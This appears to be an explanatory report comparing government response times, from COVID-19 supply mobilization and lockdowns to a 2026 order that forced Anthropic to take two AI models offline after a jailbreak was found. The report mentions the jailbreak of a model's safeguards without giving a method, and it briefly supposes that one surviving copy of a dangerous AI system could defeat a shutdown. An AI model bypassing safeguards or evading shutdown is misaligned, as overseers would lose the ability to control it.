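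Infant formula arrived even faster, but the airlift that brought it did not depend on the DPA. The first planeload came from Europe on a US Air Force cargo plane four days after President Joe Biden invoked the act in May 2022. Biden used the act to give formula makers priority over other customers for ingredients and equipment. Abbott's Michigan plant reopened on June 4, then closed for more than two weeks after a storm flooded it, and newly made formula took weeks to reach stores.

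### How much the act speeded up supplies

Agencies used the DPA and similar measures more than 100 times for COVID-19 medical supplies through September 2021, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2021). GAO had earlier counted 43 contracts and agreements, worth about $3.9 billion, in roughly the first six months. Nearly all of the approximately 181,000 ventilators ordered under priority-rated contracts had arrived by September 2020.

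These figures show how many supplies arrived, but not how many would have arrived without the DPA. The best direct evidence comes from the companies that received funding. FEDmanager's *Agencies Boost Pandemic Response with DPA* reports that they told GAO the act got them raw materials sooner. They were well placed to know, but they had an interest in praising a program that paid them. Nobody has compared their deliveries with those of similar companies that had no rating.

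The DPA probably helped some buyers get scarce parts days or weeks sooner. It had less effect on the total supply, at least at first, because a rating mostly determines whose order is filled first. In December 2020, Horizon Therapeutics warned of a shortage of Tepezza, its drug for a disease that can damage eyesight, because rated vaccine orders had taken over its manufacturer's production slots. The shortage lasted about three months. Putting vaccines first was still clearly right, but the patients affected by the shortage had no say in the decision.

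Inexperience also slowed the response. GAO found that the health department had made little use of the 70-year-old DPA before the pandemic, and that in December 2021 the department still had no plan for using it in future emergencies. The Defense Department, by contrast, gives priority ratings to about 400,000 contracts a year under the act.

### Operation Warp Speed

Operation Warp Speed, a joint program of the US health and defense departments, is the usual example of a fast mobilization, but much of the work began before the program did.

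| Date in 2020 | Event | Days since the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| January 10 | Scientists publish the virus's genetic sequence | 0 |
| January 13 | Moderna and government scientists settle on a vaccine design | 3 |
| March 16 | The first volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine | 66 |
| May 15 | Trump announces Operation Warp Speed | 126 |
| July 27 | Final-stage trials of the Moderna and Pfizer vaccines begin | 199 |
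| November 9 | Pfizer and its partner BioNTech report that their vaccine works | 304 |
| November 20 | They apply for emergency authorization | 315 |
| December 11 | The FDA authorizes the vaccine | 336 |
| December 14 | Public vaccinations begin | 339 |

The previous record for developing a new vaccine was about four years, for mumps in the 1960s. Testing took up most of the time in 2020. Designing the vaccine took three days, and the FDA took three weeks to review Pfizer's application.

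Operation Warp Speed saved time by setting up large-scale production while vaccines were still in trials. A company normally waits for good trial results before it builds a large production line, because most experimental vaccines fail. Suppose the trials take six months, and preparing a factory and making the first large batch take seven. Starting both at the same time makes the doses ready after seven months instead of 13.

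Nobody could shorten the trials much without weakening the evidence. Pfizer and Moderna each enrolled at least 30,000 people, gave two doses three or four weeks apart, and waited for enough volunteers to catch the virus. The FDA also wanted at least two months of safety data after the final dose for half of the participants. High infection rates that autumn sped up the results more than any government order could have.

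**Paying before approval**

Companies rarely make millions of doses that they may have to throw away, so the government offered to pay. Paying is worthwhile when p > C/(B + C), the same formula as the recognition threshold, where p is the chance that the vaccine works, C is the money wasted if it fails and B is the net benefit of having doses sooner if it works. With invented figures of $1 billion for early production and $20 billion for the net benefit of having doses months earlier, paying early makes sense at any chance of success above about 5 percent. The actual threshold would also have been low on any reasonable estimate, because the pandemic was costing the country so much.

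Backing several vaccines made it less likely that all of them would fail. The program chose six, two for each of three technologies. If each had an independent 30 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88 percent. The real chances were not independent, because all six targeted the same protein on the virus's surface. Four of the six received US authorization, two in 2020, one in February 2021 and one in July 2022.

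It is harder to say how much Warp Speed sped up the first vaccine. Pfizer took no US government money for development, though its partner BioNTech had support from the German government. Under Pfizer's July 2020 contract, the US would pay $1.95 billion for 100 million doses only if the FDA authorized the vaccine. The guaranteed sale reduced Pfizer's risk, but the company might have kept a similar schedule without it. Moderna depended far more on the program, receiving about $2.5 billion in federal money for development and its first 100 million doses. The program probably affected how many doses the United States had that winter more than when the first one arrived.

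**The research that came first**

The 336-day count also excludes years of earlier research. Both early vaccines used messenger RNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. In 2005, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed how to alter it so that the immune system would react less strongly to it. Other researchers developed the tiny fat particles that carry it into cells. Scientists learned how to hold the surface protein in the right shape through work on MERS, a related coronavirus discovered in 2012.

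Moderna and the National Institutes of Health had planned to rehearse a rapid vaccine response in 2020 with a different virus. When the COVID-19 sequence appeared, they mostly needed to apply a method they already had. A vaccine for a new pathogen from a less familiar family could have taken much longer.

**Missing the year-end target**

Officials aimed to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December 2020. By December 30, the government had distributed about 12.4 million doses, but federal data showed that only about 2.8 million people had received a first dose, 14 percent of the target.

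Of the 17.2 million missing vaccinations, about 7.6 million were due to doses that had not been distributed and 9.6 million to doses that had been distributed but not yet given, although late reporting exaggerates the second figure. Pfizer also halved its worldwide production target for 2020, from 100 million doses to 50 million, partly because some raw materials did not meet its standards.

More than half of the shortfall came after the doses had left the manufacturers. The federal government left most of the work of vaccinating people to states, hospitals and pharmacies, many of which were dealing with a surge in patients over the holidays. Congress did not provide the main funding for distribution until the last week of December. The country reached 20 million people in late January, less than four weeks after the target date. That was a short delay for a program of this size, but the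 virus was killing about 3,000 Americans a day.

### Why producing takes longer than stopping

Controllers cleared the skies on September 11 in two and a half hours, while Warp Speed took seven months to get a vaccine to its first member of the public. The difference is partly physical, because it takes time to grow cells, build machines, and see how trial volunteers respond to a vaccine. An order can give a product priority, but it cannot shorten these steps.

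The number of people who must act also matters, especially in production, where every contributor must deliver. If a ventilator needs parts from 50 suppliers and each has an independent 98 percent chance of delivering on time, the chance that all of them do is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 percent. A halt can involve thousands of people and still be quick, because it can mostly succeed without full compliance. If 98 percent of pilots obey an order to land, 98 percent of the planes come down. A halt loses this advantage if a single holdout can do most of the damage, as one hijacked plane can and one surviving copy of a dangerous AI system might.

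Stopping is also easier when it leads to a safe state that already exists. Some exceptions to the usual pattern suggest that having such a state matters more than whether the order is to stop or to produce.

| Measure | Type | Did the desired state or product already exist? | Time from the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing all aircraft, 2001 | Prohibition | Yes, planes could land at nearby airports | 154 minutes |
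| Restricting mask exports, 2020 | Prohibition | Yes, the masks were already in the country | 4 days |
| Flying in infant formula, 2022 | Mobilization | Yes, in Europe | 4 days to the first flight |
| GM ventilators, 2020 | Mobilization | Only in small numbers | 21 days to the first, 5 months to the last |
| COVID-19 vaccines, 2020 | Mobilization | No | 213 days to the first public vaccination |
| Removing Huawei equipment, from 2020 | Prohibition | No, small carriers needed replacements | Unfinished after more than 4 years |

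The export restriction used the DPA's allocation power. Trump signed the memorandum on April 3, 2020, and from April 7 companies needed FEMA's permission to export several kinds of protective equipment. The government also used the DPA that month to get ventilators built, but that took months.

The formula flights were a mobilization, but they started about as quickly as the export restriction because the formula had already been made and just needed to be flown across the Atlantic. Central banks can act even faster because they can create money by changing an entry in an account. The Federal Reserve got money to Bear Stearns about half a day after the firm raised the alarm.

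In the Huawei case, by contrast, the prohibition could go no faster than the mobilization it depended on. In March 2020, Congress set up a program for small American telephone companies to remove equipment made by Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese firms that officials considered a security risk. The companies had to buy and install replacements first, because otherwise their customers would have lost service. The program was short of money until Congress added about $3 billion in December 2024.

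Six cases are too few to prove a rule, and they also differed in urgency, since nobody expected Huawei's equipment to cause immediate deaths. Still, they suggest that a government considering an order to take an AI model offline should ask whether its users could manage without it. Most chatbot users could switch to another product or do the work themselves. A hospital that depended on the model to run its pharmacy would need a replacement before it could safely stop using it, and shutting the model down without one would repeat what happened when Abbott's plant closed.

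## How COVID-19 response times differed between countries

It is usually hard to tell whether a government was fast or its problem was easy, because different governments rarely face the same danger at once. COVID-19 is the main exception. Nearly every government had to deal with the same virus within a few months, and all of them had the same international warnings:

- **December 31, 2019:** China reports a cluster of pneumonia cases in the city of Wuhan.
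- **January 20, 2020:** China confirms that the virus spreads between people. It seals off Wuhan three days later.
- **January 30:** The World Health Organization (WHO) declares an international public health emergency, its highest formal level of alarm at the time.
- **January 31:** The US health secretary declares a public health emergency.
- **March 11:** The WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic.
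- **March 13:** President Donald Trump declares a national emergency.

The announcements in March got more attention, but governments had received the formal warning six weeks earlier.

### Six responses to the same warning

Taiwan began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan for symptoms on December 31, 2019, without waiting for the WHO and three weeks before its first confirmed case. Officials boarded the planes to do the checks. Taiwan banned mask exports on January 24, traced contacts and quarantined arrivals. It issued no general stay-at-home order in 2020 and recorded seven COVID-19 deaths that year.

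South Korea relied on testing. It confirmed its first case on January 20, asked companies to develop tests a week later and approved the first one on February 4. The United States authorized a government test the same day, but faulty kits kept most public laboratories from using it for weeks. When a large outbreak began in the city of Daegu in mid-February, South Korea brought it under control without a national lockdown.

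Italy, Britain, New Zealand and most American states eventually ordered people to stay at home. The table shows the number of days until that order, measured from three starting points. The United States never had a national order, so the table uses California's, which was the first by a state.

| Country | Stay-at-home order | Days from the WHO emergency | Days from the first confirmed case | Days from the first reported death |
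|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 10 | 40 | 40 | 18 |
| United States (California) | March 19 | 49 | 59 | 19 |
| United Kingdom | March 23 | 53 | 52 | 18 |
| New Zealand | March 25 | 55 | 26 | 4 days before |

Of New Zealand, Italy, Britain and the United States, New Zealand was the slowest to respond counting from the WHO's declaration but the fastest counting from its own first case. The other three countries' response times were quite different counting from their first cases, but almost identical counting from their first deaths.

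Each starting point has a bias. The WHO's declaration came on the same day for everyone, but the virus reached New Zealand about four weeks later than Italy. The first confirmed case is closest to the start of harm, but a country that tests very little will find its first case late and look faster than it was. Deaths are harder to miss, but in April 2020 California officials identified a COVID-19 death from February 6, three weeks before the death then thought to be the first in the country. Counting from that earlier death raises the American figure from 19 days to 42.

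Another way to measure response time is to count from the day a country reached a set number of cases. New Zealand announced its lockdown on March 23, when it had 102 cases. Italy had passed 100 about two weeks before it locked down the whole country.

Measured response times also depend on which action counts as the response. *Better strategies for containing COVID-19 pandemic* dates firm action in the United States from the national emergency on March 13 and in Britain from the closures that began on March 20. By those dates, the United States acted a week sooner, but declaring an emergency does not in itself reduce contact between people. Italy declared one on January 31 and was still overwhelmed in March. Time to lockdown also doesn't work as a measure for Taiwan, which acted early enough to avoid needing one.

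Most of Britain's delay came at the decision stage. Its public inquiry called February 2020 "a lost month", according to Social Care Today's *Covid Inquiry* (2025). That month, Prime Minister Boris Johnson chaired no meetings of Cobra, the government's emergency committee, and activity slowed during the school holiday.

### How the Oxford tracker scores a government

Most comparisons of more than a few countries use the Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker, which covers over 180 countries. Over a hundred students, staff and partners read news articles and government announcements and recorded each policy on a simple scale for every day it was in force. *Variation in government responses to COVID-19* (Hale, Anania and colleagues, 2022) describes the method.

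The tracker's stringency index is the average of nine scores, each from 0 to 100. Eight cover restrictions, such as closing schools or limiting travel, and one covers public information campaigns. The score for one policy is

I = 100 × (v − 0.5 × (F − f)) / N

Here v is the recorded value and N is the highest possible value. F is 1 if the tracker records whether that kind of policy is nationwide or targeted, and 0 if it doesn't. The value of f is 1 for a nationwide policy and 0 for a targeted one, so the formula subtracts half a point when the policy is targeted. If there is no policy, the score is 0.

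Hale and colleagues work through one day in an unnamed country:

| Policy | Value (v) | Highest value (N) | Scope | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School closing | 2 | 3 | Nationwide | 66.67 |
| Workplace closing | No data | 3 | No data | 0 |
| Canceling public events | 2 | 2 | Targeted | 75 |
| Limits on gatherings | 2 | 4 | Targeted | 37.5 |
| Closing public transport | 0 | 2 | None | 0 |
| Staying at home | 1 | 3 | Targeted | 16.67 |
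| Limits on internal movement | 1 | 2 | Nationwide | 50 |
| Limits on international travel | 3 | 4 | Not recorded | 75 |
| Public information campaign | 2 | 2 | Targeted | 75 |

The score for public events, for example, is 100 × (2 − 0.5)/2 = 75. The nine scores total about 395.8, so the index is 395.8/9, or 43.98.

The missing data on workplaces count as zero. If the country had in fact closed all its workplaces, the index would have been about 55. The equal weights are a bigger problem for measuring strictness, because a full nationwide information campaign adds 11.1 points, while a nationwide order to stay home except for essential trips adds 7.4.

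Federal countries are also hard to score, because the tracker counts a state's rule as a targeted national policy. Under the formula, a stay-at-home order in California alone gives the United States a score of 50 for that policy, compared with 66.67 if every state had one.

Hale and colleagues warn that the index does not measure whether a response was appropriate, effective or enforced. This makes it a poor way to rank governments by how well they responded, but it works well for finding when a government changed its rules.

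### Why some countries moved faster

In *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries*, Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues (2020) used the tracker to study when 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted five nationwide policies: closing schools, closing workplaces, canceling public events, restricting movement and running information campaigns. For each country, they counted the days from the first confirmed case until it adopted each policy, up to March 30, 2020.

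About 80 percent of the countries adopted four of the five policies within the same two weeks in March, although the virus had reached them at different times. The study estimates that each time a country adopted a policy, the daily rate of adoption among countries in the same region that did not yet have it rose by 32 percent (95 percent confidence interval 13 to 54 percent). A country's own death rate was a poor predictor of when it would adopt a policy.

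This looks like imitation, though neighbors also share travelers and news, so they might act at the same time without copying each other. The WHO's pandemic announcement also fell in the same two weeks. Sebhatu and colleagues say that accounting for the announcement did not change their main results, but they left it out of the main analysis because it overlapped so much with the spread of policies.

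Imitation probably played a part in Europe. Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist who advised the British government, later said that scientists had doubted Europe could copy China's lockdown until Italy did. Spain locked down within a week of Italy, followed by France and then Britain. A drastic measure is easier to defend once other countries have adopted it, but when a government waits for its neighbors to act, their delays hold it up too.

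Democracy had a weaker effect. Each extra point on a 100-point democracy scale lowered the rate of adoption by about 6 percent, which was barely statistically significant. The effect came mainly from school and workplace closures. More democratic countries also responded more to their neighbors. In the model, another adoption in the region raised the rate by about half in a country scoring 90, but hardly at all in one scoring 60.

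The comparison between democracies and autocracies is no clearer outside the OECD. China sealed off a city of 11 million people within days of admitting that the virus was contagious, but police had reprimanded a doctor for warning colleagues about it almost three weeks before that admission. An autocracy may carry out orders quickly but still be late to learn that they are needed. Taiwan, South Korea and New Zealand, all democracies, did well.

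Wealth and medical capacity did not guarantee speed either. The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, had ranked the United States first and Britain second for preparedness. In the OECD study, countries with more hospital beds per person adopted restrictions more slowly, perhaps because their governments felt less urgency. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), the widespread belief that Britain was well prepared contributed to its governments' failure to see how urgent the threat was.

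Many people credit Asia's fast responses to experience with SARS, a related virus that spread in 2003. Taiwan had more than 300 cases and afterwards created a central command for epidemics, which it activated on January 20, 2020. South Korea had very few SARS cases, but in 2015 it had a deadly outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus. It then changed its law so officials could approve new tests quickly in an emergency.

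Sebhatu and colleagues could not test this explanation, because Canada was the only country in their sample with more than 100 SARS cases. Canada also fits the explanation poorly, since it imposed most of its restrictions in mid-March, about when other countries did. Past epidemics may help governments respond faster mainly when they leave behind powers and routines that officials can use in the first week. Taiwan and South Korea were also close to China and had more reason to worry early, so the effect of their experience with past epidemics is hard to separate from the effect of their location.

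Federalism made the American response uneven. The first statewide stay-at-home order began in California on March 19, others were still starting on April 7, and several states never issued one. But California could act without waiting for the federal government, and a single national decision might have come later than California's. Local power helps only if local governments use it, and the UK inquiry found that the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had relied too much on the UK government to lead.

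### Rules and behavior

For measuring reaction time, an order takes effect when it changes what people do. Many people stayed home before anyone ordered them to, and others ignored the rules. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used phone records to compare visits to American businesses across boundaries where the rules differed. Visits fell by 60 percentage points in total, but legal restrictions explained only 7. Fear of infection seems to have accounted for much of the rest.

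Britain may be a similar case. The government advised people to avoid social contact on March 16, a week before the lockdown. Deaths, intensive care use and ventilator use had all peaked by April 10 (slides for Wood, Wit and colleagues, 2025, *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*). A fatal infection typically took about three weeks to cause death, so new infections probably peaked around March 20, before the lockdown. This inference is rough, and infections could have fallen much more slowly without the lockdown, but it suggests that the date of the strictest order can be a poor measure of when a response began to work.

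### What a week of delay cost

Disease modelers at Columbia University produced the best-known estimate for the United States. They estimated how quickly transmission fell in each county from March 15, 2020, then simulated the same fall starting earlier. Adam reports in *Counting the Lives Saved by Lockdowns—and Lost to Slow Action* that acting one week earlier could have prevented about 36,000 of the 65,300 deaths recorded by May 3, and that acting two weeks earlier would have prevented almost 90 percent of them.

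Other models shifted the start of measures by five days. For China, *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic* reports an estimate of 40,991 cases by the end of April if measures had started five days earlier, and 351,874 if they had started five days later. For Germany, it reports at least a threefold difference in cases for a five-day shift. The table converts these results to a common scale.

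| Place | What the model counted | Effect of a one-week delay |
|---|---|---|
| England | Deaths | 1.9 times as many |
| United States | Deaths | 2.2 times as many |
| China | Cases | 4.5 times as many |
| Germany | Cases | At least 4.7 times as many |
| New York metropolitan area | Deaths | 6.9 times as many |

New York's figure is far higher than the national one, probably because the virus was already spreading widely there in mid-March, while many other counties had few infections to prevent. A national average can understate the harm a delay causes in the place where a crisis starts.

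The German model, *Inferring change points in the spread of COVID-19*, also compared sudden restrictions with gradual ones. When both were centered on the same day, they led to fairly similar case numbers. This suggests that a government loses little by starting with partial measures while it prepares stricter ones.

In November 2025, the UK inquiry estimated that locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths by 23,000, or 48 percent, and called the response "too little, too late". England's figure comes from the model behind that estimate.

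### Criticisms of the estimates

Humpherson (2026), the head of the UK's statistics regulator, objected in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* that the inquiry's summary overstated the certainty of that number by saying modeling had "established" the reduction. Humpherson also confirmed with Ferguson that the model moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of March 16 a week earlier, so the 23,000 does not measure the effect of an earlier lockdown alone.

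The inquiry's secretary accepted that "established" was too definitive but stood by the conclusion, which rested on other evidence too (Connah, in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*). Still, the correction means that to save all 23,000 people, ministers would have had to start acting on weaker evidence than they eventually had. In the simulated scenario, voluntary measures start on March 9 and the lockdown on March 16, but according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, it became clear only by March 13 that there were several times more cases than officials had thought.

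The American estimate has similar problems. A Johns Hopkins review of *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States* points out that the model lumps all measures together, so it cannot show which one officials should have taken sooner. The reviewers also thought its results applied mainly to dense cities. The model also assumes people would have changed their behavior just as much a week earlier, when far fewer Americans had died and the danger was harder to see.

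Studies of real outcomes give less support to early orders than the simulations do. Agrawal, Cantor and Sood compared excess deaths (deaths above the usual number) across 43 countries and all US states, and found that places with earlier stay-at-home orders did not have fewer excess deaths. *Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders* found that the timing of an order had only a modest effect on when cases and deaths peaked, although the effect was stronger in regions that acted late.

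Delay could still have done harm despite these results. Governments with worse outbreaks had more reason to act early, which can hide the benefit of acting, and stay-at-home orders had less effect on people who were already staying home. The studies do cast doubt on treating the date of a stay-at-home order as the date when a country responded. The simulations are more convincing about the harm from a week's delay in reducing contact between people, by whatever means.

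Some critics think the estimates ignore the cost of the measures. Wood and colleagues put the cost of Britain's response at roughly £1 trillion in extra borrowing and lost economic activity, and the benefit at no more than 3 million years of life. That is over £300,000 per year of life saved, more than ten times what Britain's health service normally pays for a new treatment. The comparison is rough, because some of the economic damage would have happened without restrictions. The cost is also a stronger argument against long lockdowns than against early action. If the inquiry is right that earlier restrictions could have shortened the lockdown or avoided it, the delay added to the economic cost as well as the deaths.

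## The June 2026 order that took two AI models offline

On June 12, 2026, the US government for the first time forced an AI developer to withdraw its most advanced models. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using two models built on the same system, about a day after senior officials heard that users could get past the safeguards on one of them. Anthropic turned both off for everyone.

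Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the system they share can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organizations for defensive work. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against its use for hacking, and anyone could use it.

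### From warning to shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 that week and found a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic about it. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials on Thursday, June 11, during a call about another subject. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day.

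The table shows what followed, in Washington time.

| Time | Event | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| June 11 | Jassy warns the White House and Bessent | Detection ends |
| June 12, morning | Bessent, the White House chief of staff and other senior officials meet | Decision |
| About 1 p.m. | Officials reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the first of three calls | Decision |
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick | Decision and authorization have ended |
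| By about 10 p.m. | Both models are offline | Implementation ends |

Nobody has shown that the jailbreak hurt anyone, so we cannot measure the response time from the start of harm. Measured from Jassy's warning, the response took roughly a day, and most of that time went into the decision. Before the letter arrived, officials told Anthropic that controls were coming, so authorization took at most the 4 hours and 21 minutes between the first call and the letter. Implementation took another 4 hours and 39 minutes.

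Officials could decide quickly partly because they had been worrying about these models for months. Bessent was already leading the administration's response to an earlier version of Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had lost trust in Anthropic after it offered Mythos to more organizations than they had approved, including a South Korean telecommunications company they suspected of links to China. As Kingdon's work on policy windows would predict, officials adopted a measure that someone had already proposed.

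### Two accounts of the same day

The administration says it sought Anthropic's cooperation before issuing the order. An official told Axios that officials had spent hours on Friday trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). At least five companies besides Amazon had called senior officials. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the government had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt it had "proof" (*The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*, 2026). David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and described the order as a reluctant last resort.

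Anthropic says it had no warning that the government saw a threat. It had told officials about the planned release several times. A person close to the company told Freifeld of Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. An Anthropic source told Axios that the 1 p.m. call gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", without further details. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the letter did not explain the concern either.

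These accounts are partly compatible. A person close to Anthropic told Cai and Haslett that officials first asked for Amodei around noon and had him on the phone within 75 minutes. The 90-minute deadline would have expired at 2:30 p.m., almost three hours before the letter arrived, so the deadline and the hours of persuasion could both have happened that afternoon. But the official quoted by Axios said the talks began early on Friday, which is hard to reconcile with a first call at 1 p.m.

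The two sides also disagree about how dangerous the jailbreak was, and the published evidence favors Anthropic. The company later found in tests that several less capable models could identify the same software flaws. Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions. However, much of this evidence comes from Anthropic or someone it consulted, and the government has not published the NSA's assessment.

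*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two tests that officials could use. The first is whether a model adds to what attackers can already do, and the second is only whether it has a dangerous capability. The choice affects the recognition threshold. If attackers can get the same help from other models, taking one offline prevents almost no damage, so even a measure with few downsides needs near-certain evidence. Hoefer's argument for the broader second test is that nobody can take back a dangerous capability once it has spread, so officials who wait for proof that it is new may act too late.

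That argument supports a short pause better than a long ban. On June 12 officials could not be sure how much the jailbreak exposed, and turning a model off for a day or two is easy to reverse. The case for keeping Fable 5 offline weakened as tests on other models came in, but the model stayed offline for more than two weeks.

### How an "is informed" letter works

The letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department decide which goods, software and technology need an export license. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually does this through published rules. It can also send one company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a particular export now needs a license.

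The department can issue these letters quickly because they need no public comment period, and the requirement takes effect at once. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee that the letters also do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review license applications. According to S&P Global (2026), he confirmed that no interagency review had taken place in this case.

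The department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of computer chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often to particular customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letter to Anthropic was far broader because it covered every foreign national.

The order cited two legal grounds, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. The first, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, a regulation, allows a license requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence services will obtain an item. Lutnick named China and Russia among the countries of concern, but did not give the facts behind his finding.

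The letter did not tell Anthropic to turn anything off, and it did not restrict American users. It led to a complete shutdown in four steps:

1. Anthropic needed a license before exporting either model to any country or releasing it to any "foreign person", a term that leaves out US citizens and permanent residents.
2. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A Canadian using Fable 5 in Chicago would therefore count, as would Anthropic's own foreign employees.
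3. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time.
4. Violations could bring criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), so the company cut off everyone.

Officials seem to have wanted this result. In a call that evening, Amodei told Lutnick that the order meant Anthropic could not offer the model. "That's the point," Lutnick replied, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes in *The Once And Future Fable #3*.

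### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Export law applies most naturally to a model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. But Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that the weights never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model. A control on weights alone would affect foreign employees who work with them, but not ordinary users. To cover users, the government has to treat sending a question to the model and receiving an answer as an export.

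BIS's past statements are the main argument against this. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treat remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. All three were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. BIS also said in a 2016 rule that merely having potential access to a technology does not count as a release, because it does not reveal how the technology works. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

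Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers that the department might argue that access gives away the technology indirectly, because a rival can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. But the regulations already exempt a similar case. Object code, the form of a program that computers run, does not count as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the original source code from it.

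Another argument is that each answer is the export. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. On this view, it does not matter whether the user ever receives the model, because the user receives the answer. But the argument fits the June 12 letter poorly, because the letter restricted the models themselves and did not specify which controlled items their answers would help anyone make or use.

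The letter's reach was a separate problem. The regulation on military intelligence covers a list of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela, but the letter also shut out Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for concern, but finds no precedent for a worldwide ban on that basis. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) whether the department had skipped the interagency and public notice process that the law requires for emerging technologies.

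Lawyers disagree about how serious these problems are. Rozenshtein calls the legal authority plausible, while Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Fortune that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export attorney's analysis from Centre Law Group, presents the argument for the order, which is that the government has very broad authority to stop an export first and settle the technical merits later. That is a good argument for acting fast, but it does not show that using a hosted model is an export. The critics have the better case on that question, because treating such use as an export would require the department to abandon a position that companies had relied on for years.

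No court has ruled on whether the order was legal. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn it on June 23. The company dropped the case after the government lifted the controls a week later, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The legal doubts did not visibly slow compliance. Anthropic complied within five hours of receiving the order, even though it thought the order was wrong.

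### Lifting the controls

Senior Anthropic technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, but by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. Later negotiations involved the co-founder Tom Brown, who met Lutnick, while Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction, as Fortune (2026) reported. The government then lifted the controls in two stages:

- **June 26:** Lutnick allows a list of approved organizations to use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fable 5 stays restricted, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).
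- **June 30:** Lutnick withdraws the controls on both models.
- **July 1:** Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5.

Mythos 5 came back first although it had fewer safeguards, probably because its users were known organizations that officials could approve by name. Officials could not do that for the general public.

Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported jailbreak in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. If the old safeguards were that strong, the filter may have mattered less to the outcome than the company's promises.

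According to Lutnick's letter of June 30, Anthropic promised to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) objects that the letter set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal. The firm had represented Legion in its lawsuit, but the objection is fair, because a company that does not know what would trigger another order cannot do much to avoid one.

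Undoing the order took 18 days, about 90 times as long as carrying it out. The FAA also took 18 days in 2024 to approve the inspections that let the 737 MAX 9 fly again. Part of the delay with Fable 5 arose because there was no agreed test for when a jailbreak is serious. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Their proposal scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find.

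### What the case measures

The June order shows how fast the US government can make a known American company withdraw a product that runs on servers the company controls or can cut off. Officials knew whom to call and could threaten penalties, and the models did not resist. Most users also had a substitute, because Anthropic's other models stayed online.

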